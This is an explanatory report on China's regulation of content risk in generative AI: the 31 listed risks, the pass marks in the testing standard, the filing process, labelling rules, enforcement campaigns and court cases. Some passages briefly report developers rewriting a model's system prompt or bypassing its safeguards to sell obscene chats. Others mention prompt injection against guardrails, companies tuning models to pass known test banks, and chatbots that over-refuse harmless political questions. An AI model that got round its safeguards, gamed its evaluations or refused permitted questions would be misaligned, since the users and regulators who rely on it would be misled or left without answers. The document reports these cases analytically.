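# Information content security (信息内容安全) as a risk category in China's regulation of generative AI

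## What counts as a violation, and where the category comes from

Information content security (信息内容安全) is a risk category in China's regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). It covers harm in what an AI system says or shows, rather than harm such as a data leak or an accident with a robot the system controls. The category matters most for generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. A chatbot's answer can break the rules by inciting readers against the state, being pornographic, demeaning an ethnic group or spreading a harmful falsehood.

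The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) do most of the regulatory work. The CAC makes and enforces rules, and TC260 writes technical standards that turn those rules into requirements engineers can check. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but it works under the CAC's guidance.

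The category comes from three documents. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), or Interim Measures, is the binding one. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document, was the first to make the category testable. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters include companies that are subject to it, among them Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

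Chinese uses one word, 安全 (ānquán), for both "safety" and "security". TC260 has used both in English. The drafters' English title for the 2025 standard uses "security requirements", while the official English name of TC260's policy framework is the "AI Safety Governance Framework". The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who translated the Standardization Administration of China's standard, mostly chose "safety" because they judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. That reasoning only partly fits the content list. A wrong dosage from a medical chatbot is a safety problem in the ordinary English sense, but incitement to subvert the state is not, and "security" is probably closer to what the regulator means there.

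### From the internet rules to Article 4

The list of forbidden content long predates generative AI chatbots. The State Council's 2000 measures on internet information services barred websites from publishing several kinds of material, with a catch-all for anything else the law forbids. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 put similar prohibitions into a statute. In 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued its Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, which distinguish 11 types of "illegal" information from 9 types of "unhealthy" information.

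TC260 took the phrase "illegal and unhealthy information" (违法不良信息) for its 2024 document from the 2019 provisions, which regulate websites. It added a note that, for generative AI, the phrase mainly means content that shows one of 29 risks in TC260's own appendix. The 2025 standard keeps the note but drops the 2019 provisions from its definitions, so the term's working meaning now comes from TC260's list of risks for AI.

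That list comes from Article 4 of the Interim Measures. The article has five clauses, and both the companies that provide a service and the people who use it must comply with them.

1. Services must uphold the core socialist values, the Communist Party's official set of twelve, which runs from prosperity and democracy to integrity and friendship. They must not generate content that the law prohibits, and a string of examples follows, from inciting subversion to false and harmful information.
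2. Providers must take effective measures against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data, build the model and run the service.
3. They must respect intellectual property, business ethics and trade secrets, and must not use algorithms, data or platforms for unfair competition.
4. They must respect other people's rights, including health, reputation, privacy and personal information.
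5. They must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make it more transparent and its content more accurate and reliable.

Most of the first clause would have been familiar to anyone who ran a Chinese website. The larger change is in Article 9, which makes the provider of a generative AI service responsible as the *producer* of online information content. Unlike a forum, which can point to the user who wrote an offending post, the company behind a chatbot has no other author to point to, even if a user's question prompted the answer.

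The Measures apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, whether through a chat window or a programming interface. They do not cover companies, universities, research institutes and cultural bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank whose staff summarise contracts with an in-house model is therefore exempt, but on a plain reading it becomes a provider once it opens the same model to its customers. Where the state has separate rules on generative AI in news, publishing, film or artistic creation, those rules apply. Foreign companies are not exempt, and if a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can notify other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which presumably means blocking.

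### The 31 risks

Appendix A breaks Article 4 into 31 risks, in five groups that follow the article's five clauses in order. The appendix is nearly identical in TC260-003 and the 2025 standard.

| Group | Number of risks | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Listed in full below |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health; other discrimination |
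| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, monopoly and unfair competition; other violations |
| Rights of others | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information; other rights |
| Accuracy and reliability | 2 | Gross errors and useless answers, in high-stakes services |

The eight risks in the group on core socialist values are:

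- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit

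All 31 risks are things to avoid, and none of the eight items requires a model to praise anything. A company shows that its service upholds the core socialist values by showing that prohibited content is absent. However, Article 5 of the Measures encourages "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content, and in its 2024 document TC260 told providers to check what users type to guide the model towards positive answers.

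Parts of Article 4 are a little awkward to turn into a checklist, because the article imposes duties on companies, whereas a tester needs properties to check in an answer. Discrimination is easy enough to check, since a tester can read a paragraph and judge whether it demeans women or people from Henan. Monopoly is also one of the 31 risks that testers must look for in generated content, but it is hard to see how any single chatbot answer could abuse a dominant market position.

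The last two of the 31 risks concern accuracy, and they apply only to services with higher safety requirements. The appendix names critical infrastructure, automatic control, medical information, psychological counselling and, since 2025, financial information. A medical service that gives the wrong dose therefore commits a listed violation, while a general chatbot that gives the wrong year for a battle does not, unless the error is also harmful. The definition of illegal and unhealthy information leaves out these two risks, so it covers only the other 29.

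In the general provisions of its 2024 document, TC260 asked companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans or replicate itself, and to the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The appendix lists none of these dangers, so a tester who found a recipe for a nerve agent would have to classify it under terrorism, national security or danger to another person's health.

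#### How far the open-ended items reach

Appendix A gives each risk a single line, with no definition or examples. This may not matter much for pornography or incitement to terrorism, because other Chinese law and long practice fill the gap, but it matters more for "harming the national image." The appendix does not require falsehood, intent or a minimum degree of harm, and an accurate report of a food scandal can damage a country's image at least as much as an invented one.

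The catch-all at the end of the group refers to "laws and administrative regulations", which in Chinese legal usage means statutes of the national legislature and regulations of the State Council, so a ministry cannot add to the list simply by issuing a rule. Still, a developer cannot learn from the appendix what the item contains, and its contents change whenever the legislature or the State Council acts. The groups on discrimination, commercial violations and the rights of others also end in catch-alls, so four of the 31 risks specify no content of their own.

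Three answers from an imaginary public chatbot show how this works out.

If a user asks a chatbot for a leaflet and it writes one urging readers to overthrow the socialist system, the list covers that leaflet under any reading.

Another user asks how the Ming emperors rebuilt the Great Wall and gets a correct account. This is not a violation, because a subject is never a violation in itself. The Standardization Administration of China has providers keep a bank of questions that a model should *not* refuse, which cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, history and heroic martyrs, among other topics.

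A third user asks about local government debt. The chatbot writes an accurate, sourced essay concluding that central policy caused and worsened the problem. The essay incites nobody, and one reviewer could pass it. A more cautious reviewer could mark it down for harming the national image or undermining social stability, and nothing in the appendix would prove either of them wrong. Refusing to answer would not be safe either, because the standard lets a model refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to elicit illegal and unhealthy information.

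The company is the first to decide such cases. Under the standard, each provider draws up its own procedures and criteria for recognising all 31 risks. That leaves room for good judgement, but a company that expects the CAC to scrutinise its decisions has an obvious reason to be much stricter than the regulator would be. The rule against needless refusals pushes the other way, but it governs whether the model answers and has much less effect on how candid the answer is.

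### How binding the list is

Of the three documents, only the Interim Measures are legally binding on their own. The CAC issued them jointly with six other agencies, including the ministries of education and public security, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They rank below statutes and State Council regulations, and they rely largely on statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law for penalties.

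TC260-003 was neither a law nor a national standard, but TC260 wrote that it contained requirements providers "must follow" and tied it to filing (备案), the registration that a service able to shape public opinion must complete with the CAC before it opens to the public. GB/T 45654-2025 is a national standard, but the "T" in its number marks it as recommended, so a company may in principle decline to adopt it. In practice it seems much less optional, since its introduction lists support for filing as one of its purposes.

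TC260 labelled Appendix A "normative", meaning part of the requirements, in 2024, but "for reference" in 2025. The new label probably changes little, because the main text of the 2025 standard sets a minimum qualified rate, the share of sampled answers that show none of the appendix's 31 risks. A company therefore cannot meet the requirement while ignoring the appendix. CSET's editors doubt how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and the speed at which they release models. Their doubt seems better founded for requirements such as consent for every piece of personal data in a training set than for those on political content.

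### Content risk in the three Frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework has no legal force and sets no pass mark. TC260 uses it to map the risks of AI as a whole and has published a new version every September since 2024, so the three versions show how the risks listed alongside content risk have changed.

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 9 September 2024. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, provides an English text in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The Framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its application. Content comes first among the application risks, in a group on cyberspace. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, likens the Framework at that stage to a "declaration" of goals and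 principles.

In version 2.0, of September 2025, content remained an application risk, and most of the new material covered other risks. Sheehan and Singer found much fuller treatment of job losses and open-source models, whose defects can spread to every product built on them. They also found new attention to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to loss of human control over AI. TC260 added a scheme for grading risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale. Effects on society at large, such as those on employment and ethics, now formed a third class, called derivative risks.

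Xinhua reported the release of version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes but rearranges their contents. The chapter on application risks now covers AI agents first, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, followed by embodied AI such as robots, and then cyberattacks. Agents also have their own appendix.

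Illegal output also appears among the inherent risks, as the result of technical faults. An attacker can put malicious instructions in a model's input to bypass its guardrails. False or biased training data can distort the values a model learns so much that it produces illegal information. Hallucination (fluent but invented output), discriminatory results and false statements about individuals have separate entries in the same chapter. This classification is arguably more useful to an engineer than a list of forbidden outputs because it indicates where to look for the cause, but it doesn't help decide whether the essay on local debt is a violation.

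Ignoring the Framework breaks no law, but it may be unwise. In an interview for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng described version 3.0 as a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, even though it is not mandatory. Parts of the Framework also become firmer requirements over time. Sheehan and Singer recount that TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the Framework four months after version 1.0, and that some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within the following nine months. They still see control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's *binding* AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they do not expect the newer risks to displace it.

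## Testing and filing a service before launch

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public first tests it and then submits the results to the CAC, which runs its own tests. GB/T 45654-2025 covers the company's part, from choosing training data to questioning the finished model. Of its main numbers, only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers are in the main text. The others are in Appendix B, which the Standardization Administration of China offers "for reference". A provider planning to file would be unwise to treat them as optional, because TC260 set the same pass marks as requirements in 2024.

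### Choosing and cleaning the training data

Before collecting from a data source, the provider takes a random sample from it. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal and unhealthy information, the provider must not collect from that source. The provider samples again after collection and must not train on data from a source that now exceeds 5%. The Standardization Administration of China counts a domain name, a data supplier or an open-source dataset as one source. The provider can inspect samples by hand, with keywords or with a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories). The standard sets no minimum sample size for this step.

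The 5% limit on bad material applies to each source of training data separately, as Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explained when the 2024 document came out. It is often misread as a limit on the whole training set. Suppose a provider takes 99% of its data from encyclopaedias with no violations and 1% from a forum where 30% of the posts are violations. Only 0.3% of the whole set is bad, yet the provider must drop the forum. The misreading also makes the rules look laxer than they are, because the provider must still filter data from sources that pass.

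After applying that filter to all the training data, the provider checks the remaining data separately for each mode (text, images, audio and video). Reviewers examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items per mode, and at least 96% must qualify. Software checks at least 10% of the data in each mode, and at least 98% must qualify.

The machine check has the higher pass mark but is probably easier to pass. A provider may use the same keywords and classifier to filter the data and to check it, and software that missed a passage the first time will usually miss it again. The manual check is more informative. A sample of 4,000 estimates the overall share of violations to within about 0.6 percentage points, however large the dataset is. But it is of little use for detecting rare material. If one document in 100,000 contains a given kind of violation, the sample will miss it about 96% of the time.

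Some of the data rules have no numbers. A provider needs several sources for each language and mode, and it must combine foreign and domestic data "reasonably". The main clause on personal information requires consent or another legal ground in the Chinese text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025). The English translation has "and" instead of "or", which makes consent sound unavoidable.

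The rules are stricter for the much smaller sets of examples that people write or label by hand. If a spot check finds any illegal and unhealthy information in a batch of examples meant to teach the model a task, the provider must discard the whole batch. For examples meant to make answers safer, a second person must approve each one.

### Building the keyword library and the test banks

The provider also builds a keyword library and three banks of test questions. Appendix B sets a minimum total size for each of these four collections, and a smaller minimum for each risk or subject a collection must cover.

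| What the provider builds | Minimum size | Minimum for each risk or subject | Sum of those minimums | Update at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 | 200 for each of the 8 risks on core socialist values; 100 for each of the 9 on discrimination | 2,500 | Weekly |
| Content test bank | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks; 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,130 | Monthly |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | 340 | Monthly |
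| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects | 260 | Monthly |

The provider chooses how to fill the gap between the second and fourth columns. The minimums account for 2,500 keywords (8 × 200 + 9 × 100), which leaves 7,500. In the content test bank, they account for 1,130 questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), which leaves 870. A conscientious company would use the 870 to test whatever its model handles worst, but one that only wants a good score could pick questions its model already handles well and still meet the size and coverage requirements.

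Regulators may expect far more than the appendix's minimums. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the CAC asked companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them political. Both requirements are at least ten times the published minimums.

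### Questioning the model

The provider now draws at least 1,000 questions from the content test bank, puts them to the model and has reviewers judge the answers. It also draws at least 1,000 questions for a second test, in which it uses software to judge the answers. At least 90% of the answers must qualify in each test.

The 90% threshold applies to the model's raw output, which the Standardization Administration of China defines as content that comes directly from the model without further processing. Many chatbots have a separate filter that blocks or replaces bad answers before the user sees them, but the test measures answers before filtering, so a good filter cannot help a poor model pass. If a model scores 90%, fewer than one in ten of the answers users see after launch will probably break the rules, because the filter is then running and most people ask about things like homework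 or recipes rather than the topics in the test bank.

Suppose that 912 of 1,000 sampled answers qualify. The service passes with 91.2%, but another 1,000 questions would have given a slightly different score. If the sample is treated as drawn from a very large pool of similar questions, the standard error is √(0.912 × 0.088 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 89.4% to 93.0%. So the true rate could be below 90% even though the service has passed. The provider would need about 918 qualifying answers for the whole interval to be above 90%, but the standard compares the raw score with 90% and requires no margin.

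Sampling error matters more if a provider can repeat the test, and the standard sets no limit on repeats. A model with a true rate of 89% would pass about one time in six, but with three fresh samples its chance of passing at least once would be above 40%. A model with a true rate of 91% would fail about one time in eight. The interval also ignores disagreement between reviewers, which could easily be larger than the sampling error. If two reviewers differ over 30 borderline answers, like the essay on local government debt, the score moves by three points.

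As I read the arithmetic, a larger weakness is that the 90% is an average over all 31 risks, with no minimum for any one of them.

In a bank of 2,000 questions, the required 50 on inciting subversion make up 2.5%. A model that failed all 50 could still score about 97.5%. That would meet the published pass mark, although the CAC seems very unlikely to approve such a model.

Reviewers test refusals separately, drawing at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse and at least 300 from a bank of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and may refuse no more than 5% of the second.

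### Why some questions must get an answer

Without the must-answer bank, a model could score close to 100% on the content test by declining every question, because a refusal contains almost none of the listed risks. The Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reports that the CAC set the 5% cap because it did not want chatbots to evade all political topics.

A nervous company would be tempted to avoid several of the bank's 13 subjects, such as the political system and heroic martyrs. The government presumably wants chatbots to give the state's account of these subjects, which a chatbot can't do if it refuses to answer questions such as how the National People's Congress works.

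A refusal rate above 5% should reveal over-refusal, but the test covers only the questions that the provider chose to include. According to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* (2024), some companies had their models reject every question that touched on Xi Jinping. The country's leaders are not among the 13 subjects, so a company with such a model could leave Xi out of the question bank, or include only a few questions about him, and still pass. Testing the model with someone else's questions would quickly reveal the problem, especially if they included harmless ones, such as where Xi was born.

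Training to the test is harder to detect. Woo's *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*, published in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that specialised agencies now help AI companies pass the test. The 2,000 figure matches the minimum size of the content test bank, from which a provider need only sample 1,000 questions for each check. The standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it does not require the final test to use questions the model has never seen.

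A model that had memorised its test would do well on the company's own question bank but worse on new questions about the same subjects. It might handle a question in its original wording but fail when a tester rephrased it or asked it in English. Monthly updates to the banks help if the new questions differ enough from the old ones. Training on test-like questions is not always cheating, since a model trained on tens of thousands of varied questions may well have learned the general rule, which is what the regulator wants.

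### What changed from the 2024 document

According to SESEC, TC260 issued TC260-003 as a technical document because companies urgently needed a way to comply with the Interim Measures, and called for drafters of a full standard at the same time. The full standard kept the percentages and the minimum sizes of the banks but changed much of the rest.

| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
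|---|---|---|
| Manual check of training data | 4,000 items from the whole set | 4,000 items from each mode |
| Machine check of answers | 1,000 questions with keywords and 1,000 with a classifier | 1,000 questions with keywords, a classifier or similar tools |
| Coverage of the test banks | No rule on modes or languages | Every mode and language the service supports |
| Third party's foundation model | Its developer must have filed it | No such rule |
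| Information blocked under Chinese law | Barred from training | No separate rule |
| Supply chain for chips and software | Provider must assess it | No such rule |
| Users who keep entering forbidden content | Action after three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and publishes the limit |
| In-house assessment report | Signatures for three senior roles | No such rule |
| Hidden backdoors in the model | No rule | Regular checks |
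| Models that run on the user's device | No rule | Activation, local filtering and updates |

The rule on foundation models, the large general models that companies build products on, had caused the most alarm. Geopolitechs called it "a big deal" in 2024 because many Chinese start-ups were building on Llama 2, an American open-source model that nobody had filed. Removing the rule gives them only limited help, since a company that hosts an unfiled model for the public will usually have to file the service itself. Dropping the ban on blocked information in training data could matter more. A harmless page on a blocked foreign website was arguably off limits in 2024, but now it only has to pass the same checks as any other page.

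### Filing the service

The duty to file comes from Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which also requires a security assessment. Two lawyers at the Chinese firm JT&N, 朱 and 吕 (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？*, describe three situations:

- A company that offers the public its own model, or an unfiled open-source model on its own servers, generally has to file.
- A company whose app calls a filed model directly, for instance through a programming interface, normally only has to register the app (登记) with the local CAC office.
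- A company that uses AI only among its own staff generally does neither.

Many companies wrongly assume that they can launch without any procedure because the underlying model is on file. Writing prompts or connecting a filed model to a company's documents does not usually change the model's status. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, is less clear. Substantial retraining can turn the product into a new service that needs its own filing, but 朱 and 吕 found no published threshold for how much retraining that takes. They would look at whether the model's weights and abilities have changed, who controls it and who is responsible for its output.

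The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local guide to the procedure, lists what a company must submit, including the filing form, security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions. Companies that only register can leave out the assessment report. Applicants also provide two kinds of test account, one with the service's moderation layer switched on and one with it off, so officials can see both what the public would see and the raw output to which the 90% requirement applies.

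The provincial CAC office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the office is not satisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again. Otherwise, the office passes the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical evaluation. A company that fails at the national level has to start the filing again. The guide does not include the officials' questions or their pass mark, which makes it harder to coach a model for the test but also gives companies a reason to be more cautious than the standard requires.

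A service that files successfully receives a filing number, and an app built on it must display the model's name and number. Since 9 November 2026, companies have filed generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis (such as face-swapping) and blockchain services through a single website. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced the website in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

Filing has become routine. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered apps or functions at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the totals had reached 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 497 new filings in those ten months exceeded the 446 in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster, with 224 in September and October alone, as more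 companies built on models that others had already filed. The notice counts only services that completed the process, so people outside the CAC cannot tell from it how many failed or gave up.

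## Monitoring, labelling and penalties after launch

Once a service has its filing number and opens to the public, the provider must monitor what users type and how the model responds for as long as the service runs.

### The running duties

GB/T 45654-2025 requires the provider to screen users' inputs with keywords, a classifier or similar tools. The provider must publish a rule under which it suspends a user's service, or takes a similar step, after the user enters illegal and unhealthy information a certain number of times in a row or in one day. The provider sets that number. It must also monitor for malicious inputs that try to bypass the model's guardrails.

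Besides software, the provider needs monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service, though TC260 gives no ratio. Their duties include analysing complaints and keeping up with national policy, so they have to learn what has recently become sensitive. The weekly keyword update probably serves the same purpose, since a coded nickname for an official can spread within days, much faster than a provider can retrain a model. The monthly update of the test banks lets the provider check whether the model itself can handle the new subject. The provider repeats its in-house assessment after any important change to the model.

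Models that run on a phone or laptop are harder to supervise, because an answer may never pass through the company's servers. The standard therefore moves some of the checks onto the device. A security module compares generated content with a keyword library and keeps logs, which the device uploads when it is online or makes available for local export. The device also downloads new keywords when it connects. If it stays offline, it keeps its old list, and the standard doesn't require the model to stop working after a certain time offline.

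Assessors check most of these duties by reading rules and logs, and they interview the monitoring staff. Violations in real conversations have no numerical limit comparable to the 90% pass mark, so a company could in principle satisfy the assessors without a good estimate of how often its users see a bad answer.

### When an illegal answer gets through

Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, stop transmitting it and remove it. The provider must then correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities.

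If a chatbot writes a separatist leaflet, the company could block similar requests with a filter the same day and delete the leaflet from the user's history and any shared link. Retraining the model would take longer. The Chinese central government asks for prompt action but sets no deadline in hours or days. The duty begins only when the provider discovers the content, which gives companies some reason not to look hard, because they must report the failures they find.

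Article 14 also covers people who use a service for illegal activities. The provider can warn them, limit their functions, or suspend or end their access, and it must keep records and report the illegal use. The duty to keep records does not extend to all users' conversations, because Article 11 forbids providers from illegally keeping inputs that identify a user.

### Visible and embedded labels

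Labelling rules apply to AI-generated content whether or not it is harmful. Four agencies, including the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, issued the rules in March 2025 (Loeb & Loeb, *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1*, 2025). The rules and a technical standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. This standard is mandatory, unlike the recommended standard on generative AI services (Inside Privacy, 2025).

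The rules require two kinds of label. People can notice an explicit label, such as a line of text on an image. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata and identifies the provider and the item. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a service that lets users download or export content must make sure the file carries the explicit label too.

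When someone uses an app to generate a realistic video of a flood that never happened, the app adds both a visible label and a metadata label. The person who posts the video must declare that it is AI-made, and the social media platform must check the metadata and add a warning if it confirms or suspects AI generation. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) describes this division of duties. A user can remove both labels fairly easily by cropping out the visible one and making a screen recording, which doesn't carry over the original metadata. The platform then has to rely on its own detection software. Labelling also doesn't make illegal content legal, so the flood video may still be a harmful falsehood even with both labels intact.

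The CAC began penalising apps for missing labels within three months of the rules taking effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* records the first of these actions on 25 November 2025. In February 2026, TechNode (2026) reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. Some of those accounts had also impersonated public figures or invented incidents, so the campaign addressed deception as well as missing labels.

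ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the best-known company to face a labelling penalty. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced sanctions over three of its products, the video editor Jianying (CapCut), the character chat app Maoxiang (Catbox) and the image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina). According to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026), local regulators summoned the operators, issued warnings, ordered corrections and penalised the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether those penalties were heavy.

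### What regulators can impose

Regulators impose fines under laws other than the Interim Measures, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can use the Interim Measures to warn the company, criticise it publicly or order corrections. They can also suspend the service if the company refuses to make the corrections or the case is serious.

The amended Cybersecurity Law came into force in January 2026. The law firm Merits & Tree (2026), in *人工智能月刊*, called it a foundation for AI governance. The amendment raised the maximum fine for a company that fails to stop or remove banned information from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million). The new maximum applies where the consequences are especially grave. The limit is 2 million yuan in serious cases and 500,000 yuan in ordinary ones.

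Suspension of the service would probably hurt a large company far more than the highest fine. Published AI cases rarely mention fines. On 15 September 2026 the CAC published ten enforcement cases on cybersecurity, data and AI. Six involved fines, for failings such as data leaks and the unlawful collection of facial images, but neither of the two AI cases did.

The first of those two concerned a Sichuan company's mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat. It offered AI chat and image generation without visible or embedded labels and had not met the security assessment rules. The CAC had it taken offline.

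In the other case, a company in Jiangsu ran two websites as an "API relay", passing users' questions to several other companies' models and returning the answers. It had not carried out a security assessment. Regulators warned it, ordered corrections and told it to deal strictly with the people responsible. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) lists this as one of four cases in the batch that companies should study. In both AI cases, the CAC cited a content security *risk* and did not describe any illegal answers.

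### The campaigns

Most published enforcement comes from campaigns, in which the CAC sets priorities for a few months and local offices and platforms carry them out. The 2026 campaign against AI misuse had two phases. On 2 September the CAC reported that in the second phase more than 5.61 million items were removed and action was taken against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. These figures cannot include the first phase, because the CAC had already reported over 6 million items by 6 July.

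| | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported on | 20 June 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Items removed | over 960,000 | over 6 million | over 5.61 million |
| Accounts | over 3,700 | over 26,000 | over 49,000 |
| AI products, websites and apps | over 3,500 | over 14,000 | over 2,400 |

The 2025 figures come from *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025). For the first phase in 2026, the CAC reported about six times as many removals, seven times as many accounts and four times as many products as for the first phase in 2025.

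The drop in products between the two phases of 2026 mostly reflects a change of focus. In the first phase, regulators targeted unfiled models, weak filters, missing labels and poisoned training data. They also removed nine open-source datasets and took more than 1,300 AI goods off sale. In the second phase, they concentrated on what people posted.

The growth since 2025 is a poor measure of how much worse AI content has become. China's generative AI users more than doubled in 2025, to 602 million, according to China Daily, and the labelling rules created a violation that did not exist during the first phase of the 2025 campaign. Regulators may also have tried harder.

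It is unclear how officials counted the removals. TechNode (2025) reported on 12 June that Shanghai had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents. Eight days later, the national totals were only 960,000 items and 3,500 products. Shanghai, where Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD are based, may have accounted for about 85% of the removed items, but local and national officials may also have counted differently.

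Nor can the totals show how many removals were mistakes, how many were copies of one video, or what share of all AI content broke the rules. The CAC does not break them down by the 31 risks. Above all, they say little about chatbots. Of the seven types of case that the CAC described in September, six concerned accounts on social media:

- vulgar or absurd AI remakes of classic novels
- false information, such as invented disasters
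- impersonation with cloned faces and voices
- violent or vulgar material
- content harmful to minors
- AI-run accounts that posed as real people

Only the seventh concerned AI products. Several sites hosted AI agents whose cover images, profiles or conversations contained pornography or other material harmful to minors.

### What the courts have punished

Courts have gone further than the CAC has in its published cases in holding people responsible for a model's output. The best-known prosecution concerns Alien Chat, an AI companion app launched in June 2023. Its developers connected it to a language model from outside China and rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that govern its behaviour, so that the model would produce obscene chats.

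The app had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid a total of 3.63 million yuan. Police sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene. Those chats involved 141 of the 150 users, so it is hard to attribute them to a few people with unusual requests.

In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two defendants to prison, one for four years and the other for one and a half. On 3 December 2026, the appeal court upheld both sentences but changed the offence from making obscene material for profit to making and distributing it (Yangtse Evening Post, *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判*, 2026).

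In a similar case, a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang, convicted six people who had bypassed a model's safeguards and sold obscene chats and images through a foreign platform. The service made over 370,000 still images but took in only about 170,000 yuan. The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users acted within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. Their sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, according to Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026).

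This fits the Interim Measures, which treat a provider as the producer of its content, but the criminal reasoning is narrower because it depends on the developers having deliberately broken the model's safeguards. A company whose chatbot occasionally produces pornography despite reasonable precautions would be in a very different position. The judge also warned against sentencing by volume alone, since AI can easily produce thousands of images, and wanted courts to distinguish private exchanges from public distribution.

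Users can be liable too. In March 2026, a Beijing court ruled on AI videos about a dead livestreaming host, China Daily reported in July. The host's agency had sued the person who made the videos, which falsely claimed that the host had relied on pills and alcohol to work and had been under pressure to stream for 15 hours a day. The court held that users must verify AI-generated content before they publish it, and ordered the defendant to apologise and pay compensation. It also counted the failure to label the videos against the defendant.

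Private lawsuits also enforce parts of the list that campaigns mostly ignore. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports that two AI providers in Hangzhou had to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for mass-producing fake product endorsements. This was unfair competition, one of the commercial violations among the 31 risks.

### Why the published cases contain so little politics

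Subversion, threats to national security and separatism come first in the list of 31 risks, but none of the seven types of case published in September 2026 concerned them. Similarly, The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) gave rumours and vulgar content as the priorities for the next phase of the 2025 campaign.

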